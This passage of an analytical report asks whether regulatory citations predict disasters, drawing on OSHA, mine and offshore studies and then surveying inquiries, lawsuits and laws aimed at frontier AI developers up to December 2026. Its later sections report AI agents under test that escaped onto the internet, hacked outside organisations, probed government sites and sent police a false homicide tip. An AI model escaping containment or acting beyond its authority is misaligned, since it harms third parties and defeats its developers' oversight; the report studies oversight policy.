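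Violations and incidents did not always go together, however. Each additional 100 feet of water was associated with an 8.5 percent higher chance of a reported incident on an average platform, yet inspectors found slightly fewer violations on platforms in deep water. A ranking by violations would therefore have made deepwater platforms look a little safer than shallow ones, despite their higher chance of an incident. The depth itself may not cause the incidents, but deepwater work is technically harder, and inspectors can cite only what the rules cover.

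BP showed the same mismatch: it was more likely than most other large producers to report an incident, but less likely to receive an enforcement action during an inspection. Muehlenbachs and colleagues could not tell whether BP reported its incidents more conscientiously or inspectors treated it more leniently. Before Deepwater Horizon, an outsider might have read these figures either way. The researchers studied fixed production platforms, not drilling rigs, and described their findings as preliminary.

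A later review of offshore evidence, the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), gave more weight to the kind of incident than to the number of violations. It concluded that injury rates do not indicate the risk of disaster and that process safety incidents should be a better guide. This conclusion rested on the judgement of an expert committee, not on a statistical test. The committee also noted that violations per inspection can change with government policy.

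Figures from the Gulf show that the violation rate can fall even when companies lose control of wells more often. Violations per inspection in well operations fell overall between 2011 and 2021. But in 2021 companies lost control of wells almost twice as often per hour worked as in 2013, the previous peak. Only four such events occurred in 2021, so chance may explain much of the rise.

Even process safety incidents do not directly show how likely a disaster is. Offshore wells have several layers of defence, so one failed barrier rarely leads to a major accident. The National Academies therefore treated such failures as reasons to investigate further, and hoped that better data would eventually support predictions.

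The industry also tracks how much critical maintenance, inspection and testing companies finish as planned. In 2021, operators reporting to the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry body, completed an average of 89.2 percent, with individual companies ranging from 72.4 to 100 percent. A range that wide could help separate stronger companies from weaker ones if the figures, which the companies report themselves, are accurate. The unfinished work would appear in an enforcement record only if an inspector cited it.

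### How far inspections reduce injuries

The evidence that inspections prevent injuries is stronger than the evidence that citations predict them, because OSHA has chosen some inspections partly at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected sites had a 9.4 percent fall in injury rates (plausible range 2.1 to 17.7 percent) and a 26 percent fall in the cost of injuries.

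The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs or were more likely to close. This makes it less likely that injuries fell only because the firms had shrunk. They measured injuries using workers' compensation claims, which may be more accurate than firms' own injury counts.

Inspectors never visited some of the workplaces that OSHA had picked, so the study was not quite a randomised trial. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Research Synthesis* rated its causal evidence as moderate for this reason. It assessed 27 studies of OSHA's activities, and rated five as moderate and none as high. Of those five, it considered only the Californian study highly relevant to current policy.

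The other four studies used data from the 1970s and early 1980s, and their results were mixed. In 1973, factories inspected early in the year had 16 percent fewer injuries over the whole year than those inspected late, but in 1974 the difference was smaller and not significant. A similar comparison for 1976 and 1977 found no clear benefit. The last two studies found that inspectors cited fewer hazards on each further visit to a factory, with the largest drop between the first and second visits.

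Because of that drop, 20 citations from a factory's first inspection are less worrying than 20 from its fifth. The first may produce a long list because nobody has looked before. By the fifth, the factory may receive few citations because it has already corrected the obvious faults.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) extended the Californian result to other states, using a larger OSHA programme. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (those that caused an employee to miss work) over the next five years. This was a 9 percent reduction, which implies that a typical workplace in the study would otherwise have had about 27 such injuries.

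OSHA drew up yearly lists of workplaces with high injury rates. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software picked a random subset. Johnson and colleagues could therefore compare 6,977 cases in which the software had assigned a workplace for inspection with 9,164 in which it had not, all from lists for 2001 to 2010. The comparison was imperfect because inspectors visited only 78 percent of the assigned workplaces within four years and also visited 28 percent of the others. Injury data were missing for about 15 percent of cases in each group.

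The 9 percent effect and the 2 percent effect found at factories between 2016 and 2020 measure different things. The 9 percent figure comes from planned inspections of workplaces that already had high injury rates, and it covers several years. The 2 percent figure averages all types of inspection at a broader group of factories and covers only the following year.

An effect of 9 percent also helps show how much inspections can distort a test of whether citations predict injuries. If a cited factory had twice the normal injury rate and an inspection cut it by 9 percent, the factory would still have about 1.8 times the normal rate, so the test would miss only a small part of the original danger. This reasoning applies to everyday injuries, but a single repair, such as connecting a blowdown drum to a flare, might remove most of the risk of a particular explosion.

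### Choosing workplaces by statistical prediction

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces each year, so it matters which ones they choose. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data, to test other ways of choosing. They trained their models on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to the lists from 2007 to 2010, so the test used only information that OSHA would have had at the time.

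One model predicted where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and another predicted which workplaces would have the most injuries. Inspecting the workplaces selected with the first model could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as inspecting the ones OSHA chose, and using the second model could have prevented nearly as many. Johnson and colleagues estimated that either approach would have produced up to $850 million in social benefits over the decade.

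In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an article for a general audience in The Regulatory Review, the same three researchers explain why OSHA's method did worse. A workplace with past injuries may no longer be among the most dangerous, and the most dangerous workplace may not be the one that improves most after an inspection. They also acknowledge that machine-learning models can be hard to explain, which raises questions of fairness if a firm wants to know why it was chosen for inspection.

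OSHA still uses the injury and illness figures that employers submit to choose workplaces for its main planned inspection programme outside construction, according to ISHN's *OSHA Updates Inspection Program For Workplaces With Highest Injury, Illness Rates* (2025). The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* says that relying on injury rates alone leads inspectors to visit many firms that comply fully with the rules and to miss firms that underreport injuries or have hazards that have not yet seriously hurt anyone.

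The second problem matters more for disasters, as Texas City's low injury rate showed, and better statistical methods would not necessarily solve it. A model trained to predict injuries that cause missed work will give higher scores to workplaces where such injuries are common, so inspectors who rely on it could overlook a refinery with few injuries but a badly designed relief system. Training a model to predict explosions would require records of far more explosions than any regulator has.

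### Which parts of a record are most useful

Repeated violations have the best support as a warning sign. Factories with violations over several years had higher accident rates, while those with isolated violations did not, and offshore platforms with one violation tended to have more later. Repeated violations may be a better sign partly because chance can affect the result of a single inspection, and several inspections are more likely to show how a site normally operates.

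In the mine study by Yorio and colleagues, citations for hazards likely to cause serious injury and for gross negligence were no better than citations in general at identifying mines with more injuries the next year. High fines may even be followed by improvement. The U.S. Department of Labor lists several studies in which injuries fell after inspections that led to penalties, in one case for three years, although its reviewers had little confidence that the inspections were the cause. The severity of past injuries seemed more useful as a warning sign, because a mine with more than 100 lost days had a higher risk of a death than one with a few.

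It is harder to judge how quickly a record goes out of date, because most of these studies compared one year only with the next. Pulsipher and colleagues found that violations were less than half as strongly associated with accidents a year later as with accidents in the same year. In one study that the U.S. Department of Labor reviewed, inspectors found more violations the longer it had been since their last visit. A clean inspection from five years ago is thus weaker evidence of safety than one from last year. But a long record shows whether problems recur, so discarding everything older than a year or two would lose information.

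The evidence that relevance to the hazard matters is suggestive but indirect. Near misses such as roof falls and fires distinguished mines that later had deaths from other mines much better than ordinary injuries did, though the type of mine may explain some of this. The offshore committee preferred process safety incidents to injury rates for similar reasons. None of these researchers checked whether a cited hazard matched the cause of a later accident.

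Some evidence suggests that the cited hazard may not always need to match the one that later causes harm for a citation to be a warning sign. In a 2005 study that the U.S. Department of Labor summarises, Mendeloff and Gray found that inspections with penalties were associated with fewer injuries, both of the kinds that OSHA's rules address and of other kinds. If the inspections caused this, managers must have improved safety beyond the cited hazards. Conversely, a firm that ignores its citations may also be neglecting dangers that no inspector has cited. Fan and colleagues' finding that cited firms went on to break different rules also suggests this.

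## The enforcement record of frontier AI developers

Inspectors have cited mines and factories for decades, so researchers can test whether those citations warn of disasters. Frontier AI developers have no such history. The European Union's first duties for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and California's law on the most advanced models followed in January 2026. By early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had faced inquiries, demands and lawsuits over safety, but apparently no regulator or court had made a final finding that any of them had broken a law written for frontier AI.

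### Inquiries and lawsuits up to December 2026

Inquiries and lawsuits are not citations, because in an inquiry an authority is still gathering evidence, and in a lawsuit it makes allegations that a court has yet to test.

| First step | Authority | Developer | Legal basis | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Power to study an industry | Orders for information about companion chatbots and minors |
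| January 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia | xAI | National rules on online content | Temporary blocks on the Grok chatbot over sexualised images, later lifted |
| January 2026 | Ofcom (Britain) and the European Commission | X, the social network in xAI's corporate group | Online Safety Act; Digital Services Act | Inquiries into Grok's images |
| January 2026 | California's attorney general | xAI | State law | Inquiry into Grok's images, then a demand to stop |
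| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive | State law | Lawsuit over harm to users |
| Summer 2026 | FTC | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Ban on unfair or deceptive acts | Inquiry, with subpoenas in October |
| August 2026 | European Commission | Developers it did not name, reportedly including OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Act | Binding requests for information; formal proceedings planned |
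| October 2026 | Eight states | OpenAI | Consumer protection and public nuisance law | Lawsuits over harm to users |

The FTC, the main American consumer protection agency, confirmed its current investigation on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the case in the summer without telling the public. On 14 October it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* describes a 50-page demand to each company, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, whom it did not name.

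*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported at the start of October that the FTC had not said whether it had found a violation. The investigation's legal basis may also limit what the FTC can find. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, and that such cases can end in civil penalties. The FTC could penalise a developer for telling customers that a model was safer than it was, but a laboratory test that went wrong and damaged another company may be harder to fit into consumer law.

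The European Commission is enforcing a law written for AI. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first binding requests to 29 August 2026, less than a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission's AI Office sent two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. The other, about copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

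Press reports have sometimes merged the two. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says the Commission is reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. If Mondaq's account is right, that number greatly overstates the scope of the safety inquiry. Arab48 does add that a request is not proof of a violation.

The Commission did not publicly name the developers it questioned, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Summarising that report, Constantin says in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the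 Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The largest group of lawsuits concerns ChatGPT's conversations with its users. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The states accuse the company of misleading users about safety and creating a public nuisance, according to the news agency Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which carries a Reuters story. They allege that the chatbot reinforces delusions, coaches people to harm themselves and helps them plan violence. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product.

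OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Florida had sued first, in June. Its attorney general had already begun a criminal inquiry into whether ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that OpenAI denies a connection.

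Counting these cases would overstate the independent evidence they provide. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) points out that the states make similar claims but each sued in its own state court. One dispute can therefore appear as eight cases. A search by company name could also return several defendants for a single complaint, since West Virginia named eight OpenAI entities in its suit.

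Most of the alleged harm was to individual users, so the suits are more like a record of personal safety than of process safety. But the states also cite cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management, and they ask the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. The states request this restriction as a remedy and do not allege a corresponding breach.

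In December 2025, before the lawsuits, 42 attorneys general sent AI companies a letter warning about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions, citing at least six deaths. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* lists all five developers among the recipients. Like OSHA's hazard alert letters, the letter described a danger without finding a violation. Because all five developers received it, it does not help distinguish among them.

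xAI's record is mostly about pictures. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including some who appeared to be children, regulators on three continents acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia went furthest by cutting off access. Any later ruling in the British or European case would concern illegal images on a social network. It would say little about whether xAI can keep its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside a test environment.

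### Penalties and restrictions to count separately

Privacy cases should be counted separately. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT's use of personal data and its lack of age checks. OpenAI appealed, so the fine should count as a privacy penalty only if it survived the appeal. In February 2026 the British and Irish data protection authorities opened inquiries into Grok's images.

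Competition cases would distort a ranking by money even more. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. Ranked by total fines, Google would look like the most troublesome of the five developers, though the fine had as little to do with safety as BP's propane case did. The FTC's 2024 study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers also concerned competition.

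The US government's actions against Anthropic are harder to classify. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes the company's prospectus for its stock market listing. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions.

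These steps did Anthropic more immediate harm than any inquiry in the table. But officials can restrict exports because of what a model can do, without finding that its developer broke a safety rule. The June restrictions are therefore weak evidence of poor management, though an outsider could reasonably read them as a sign of a powerful model, which has some bearing on risk.

### What regulators are allowed to see

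American regulators have no programme for inspecting frontier AI developers and citing violations, as OSHA does with factories. In *United States*, a summary of the new requirements, the lawyer Tam describes a federal administration that has favoured voluntary safeguards, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September 2026. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed compulsory audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, but none of these bills has become law. The binding rules that exist come from the European Union and a few states.

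| Law | When it takes effect | Who can look inside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, through demands for documents and its own tests of models |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No dedicated inspectors; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
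| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Independent auditors, once a year |

Two of the four laws could not have produced any citations by December 2026. Connecticut has also passed a narrower law on whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks.

The AI Act gives regulators the most access. Developers whose models could cause widespread harm must test them, protect them from intruders, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to produce documents and can fine it for a reply that is wrong, incomplete or misleading. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. In extreme cases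 the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market.

The Commission has had little time to use these powers. According to a European Commission press release, enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. During that year, a developer could have broken the rules without risking a fine. Similarly, PG&E received few electric citations before 2015 because the utility regulator's staff could not yet issue them. Models released before the duties began also have a transition period, so two models from one company may face different rules at the same time.

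Until August, EU regulators had no right to examine the models, so they could not have cited a fault in one unless its developer gave them access. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no such offer, according to CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model*. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by then only Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly.

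The AI Office is also small for the job. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts assists the office and can request information and formally warn it about a dangerous model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel's members took up their posts in June 2026. According to a European Commission page, they held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what companies tell it.

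Whether the Act covers laboratory tests is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development on a model that has not yet reached the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the developers' tests beyond the Commission's reach. The exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a product outside the laboratory, which does not describe an agent that escaped. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have to drop the case however careless the companies were, and outsiders could then infer very little about safety from the absence of a fine.

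California relies mainly on disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation. Because each developer writes its own framework, a company that makes detailed promises has more ways to break the law than one that makes vague ones. Anyone comparing developers' violations under SB 53 would therefore need to account for how strict each framework was.

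California's duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. They must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's systems during an evaluation but hurt nobody, the incident might not meet any of these definitions.

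Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may not learn which company was involved. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and the emergency services office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. OSHA's database, by contrast, names the employer, though it has many gaps. New York's law will set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, so regulators should hear of some incidents sooner from January 2027. Whether the public also hears sooner will depend on what the new office publishes.

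### Whether a citation came before the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got onto the internet and hacked outside organisations without permission. Both companies disclosed the incidents, and the Associated Press summarised them in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

Neither company appears to have received a safety citation beforehand. A rule that flagged any frontier AI developer with a citation under an AI safety law would have flagged nobody at the start of July 2026. The rule had no chance to work, because OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act and before the New York law took effect or the Illinois audits began.

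A looser rule would have done better on paper. It would flag every developer that faced a lawsuit, a block or a trade restriction from a government in the first half of 2026. That rule would have flagged OpenAI for Florida's suit, Anthropic for the Commerce Department's restrictions, and xAI for the blocks on Grok. The first two are hits and xAI is a false alarm, while Google and Meta are correctly left out. But three developers drawn at random from the five would include both OpenAI and Anthropic 30 percent of the time, and the rule was written after the event. None of the three actions concerned agents escaping from tests, so any match between the flag and the incidents may be a coincidence.

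The outcomes are uncertain too. The Associated Press wrote that unnamed "other tech companies" had disclosed similar behaviour by their agents. Google, Meta or xAI may have had incidents that they did not notice or announce. The two companies with the most public inquiries also published the most about what went wrong. BP's offshore incident reports were ambiguous in the same way.

The inquiries since then came too late to warn of the summer's incidents, but they could still be early signs of something later. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into several government sites and that one sent a false tip about a homicide to police in Philadelphia. The FTC's investigation was already public when these reports appeared, but it was a weak success as a warning because Anthropic's own disclosure in the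 summer had pointed to the same danger two months before the FTC confirmed anything.

It is also unclear whether these events count as disasters. They damaged other organisations' security, but they are closer to a gas release that did not ignite than to Texas City. Near misses were a useful warning sign in mines, but no comparable study of AI developers exists, and five companies over one year would provide too little data for one.

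### Few breaches or few inspections

A clean enforcement record can mean that a company broke few rules or that nobody was able to detect its breaches. It is stronger evidence for the first explanation when breaches are more likely to lead to citations. If each breach independently leads to a citation with probability d, a company with n breaches has a clean record with probability (1 − d)ⁿ.

Take two invented developers, one with a single breach and the other with ten.

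| Chance that each breach leads to a citation | Clean record after one breach | Clean record after ten breaches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 70% | 2.8% | 25 |

A clean record is good evidence that a company is careful only if enforcement is strong. When enforcement is weak, a careless company is almost as likely to have one. Nobody knows the value of d for frontier AI developers, but it was probably close to zero before August 2026, because regulators had few legal powers to discover breaches and, in the EU, no power to fine developers. Even with its missed inspections, the Deepwater Horizon had far more compulsory visits from a regulator than any frontier AI developer has had.

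Some evidence supports the more favourable reading. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents and gave the Commission documents before it could compel them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies called for tighter controls and pointed to their decisions to pause testing and hold back models that fell short of safety standards.

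Such pauses suggest that the companies take some dangers seriously, but they may not appear in an enforcement record. If a developer finds a model too dangerous to release and acts on its own, no regulator issues an order, even though outsiders would want to know what the developer found.

The companies may also have broken few rules because few existed. SB 53 mostly regulates what developers publish, and the AI Act may not cover the tests in which agents escaped. Similarly, no regulation covered the danger posed by the cement in BP's Macondo well. If this explanation is right, the developers could be fully compliant and still unsafe, and more inspectors would not help until the rules changed.

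According to etailment, a European Commission spokesperson said in September that it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that some companies were under competitive pressure and might release products they had not tested enough. She also said that talk of extreme danger could be partly marketing, but that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. In America, Iowa's attorney general accused OpenAI of lying to the state's residents, and Kansas's attorney general said the states would not wait for Congress.

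Anthropic sees a different bias in the record. It warned in its prospectus that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate attention from the government, and Curi thought the FTC's demand for testimony appeared to support this. The agency had publicly confirmed such demands only for Anthropic, although it said people at other companies had received them too. If officials are choosing targets for political reasons, Anthropic's record will grow faster than its rivals' even if the company is no more dangerous. The FTC can cite the incidents Anthropic disclosed as an ordinary reason to investigate, but OpenAI had disclosed an incident at least as serious, so it is hard for outsiders to explain why the agency has said different things about the two companies.

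Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI argues that the present checks are enough. On 18 September California's governor ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful models, and both companies sent him proposals. According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, both want independent experts to check developers' safety evidence. They also want incident reporting widened to cover models that get round their restrictions or exceed their authority, which would probably bring the incidents of 2026 within the rules.

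They differ on how the checks should work.

| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Independent assessment of safety claims, with published results | Yearly compliance audits, with separate technical reviews when serious risks arise |
| Access or scope | Assessors see the most powerful models and internal information | Technical reviews cover training, testing and internal use |
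| Other main proposal | Risk reports at least every six months | Common standards developed with the federal standards institute, NIST |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The attorney general could ask a court for a temporary suspension | Developers must build shutdown mechanisms and use them |

Anthropic's version would create a fuller public record than OpenAI's. An assessment published every few months could reveal a problem long before a fine did, and a request to a court for a suspension would be public and dated. A state-run fund would pay the assessors, so that they did not depend on the company they were judging. Under OpenAI's version, a developer could shut down a dangerous system itself, which would be faster than going to court but might leave no public record.

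Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by iXBT, wanted independent overseers to examine what a developer had failed to do as well as what it had done. Citations have always recorded inaction poorly, as with BP's missing relief study at Texas City, and a developer that never tests for a danger will have no failed test to report.
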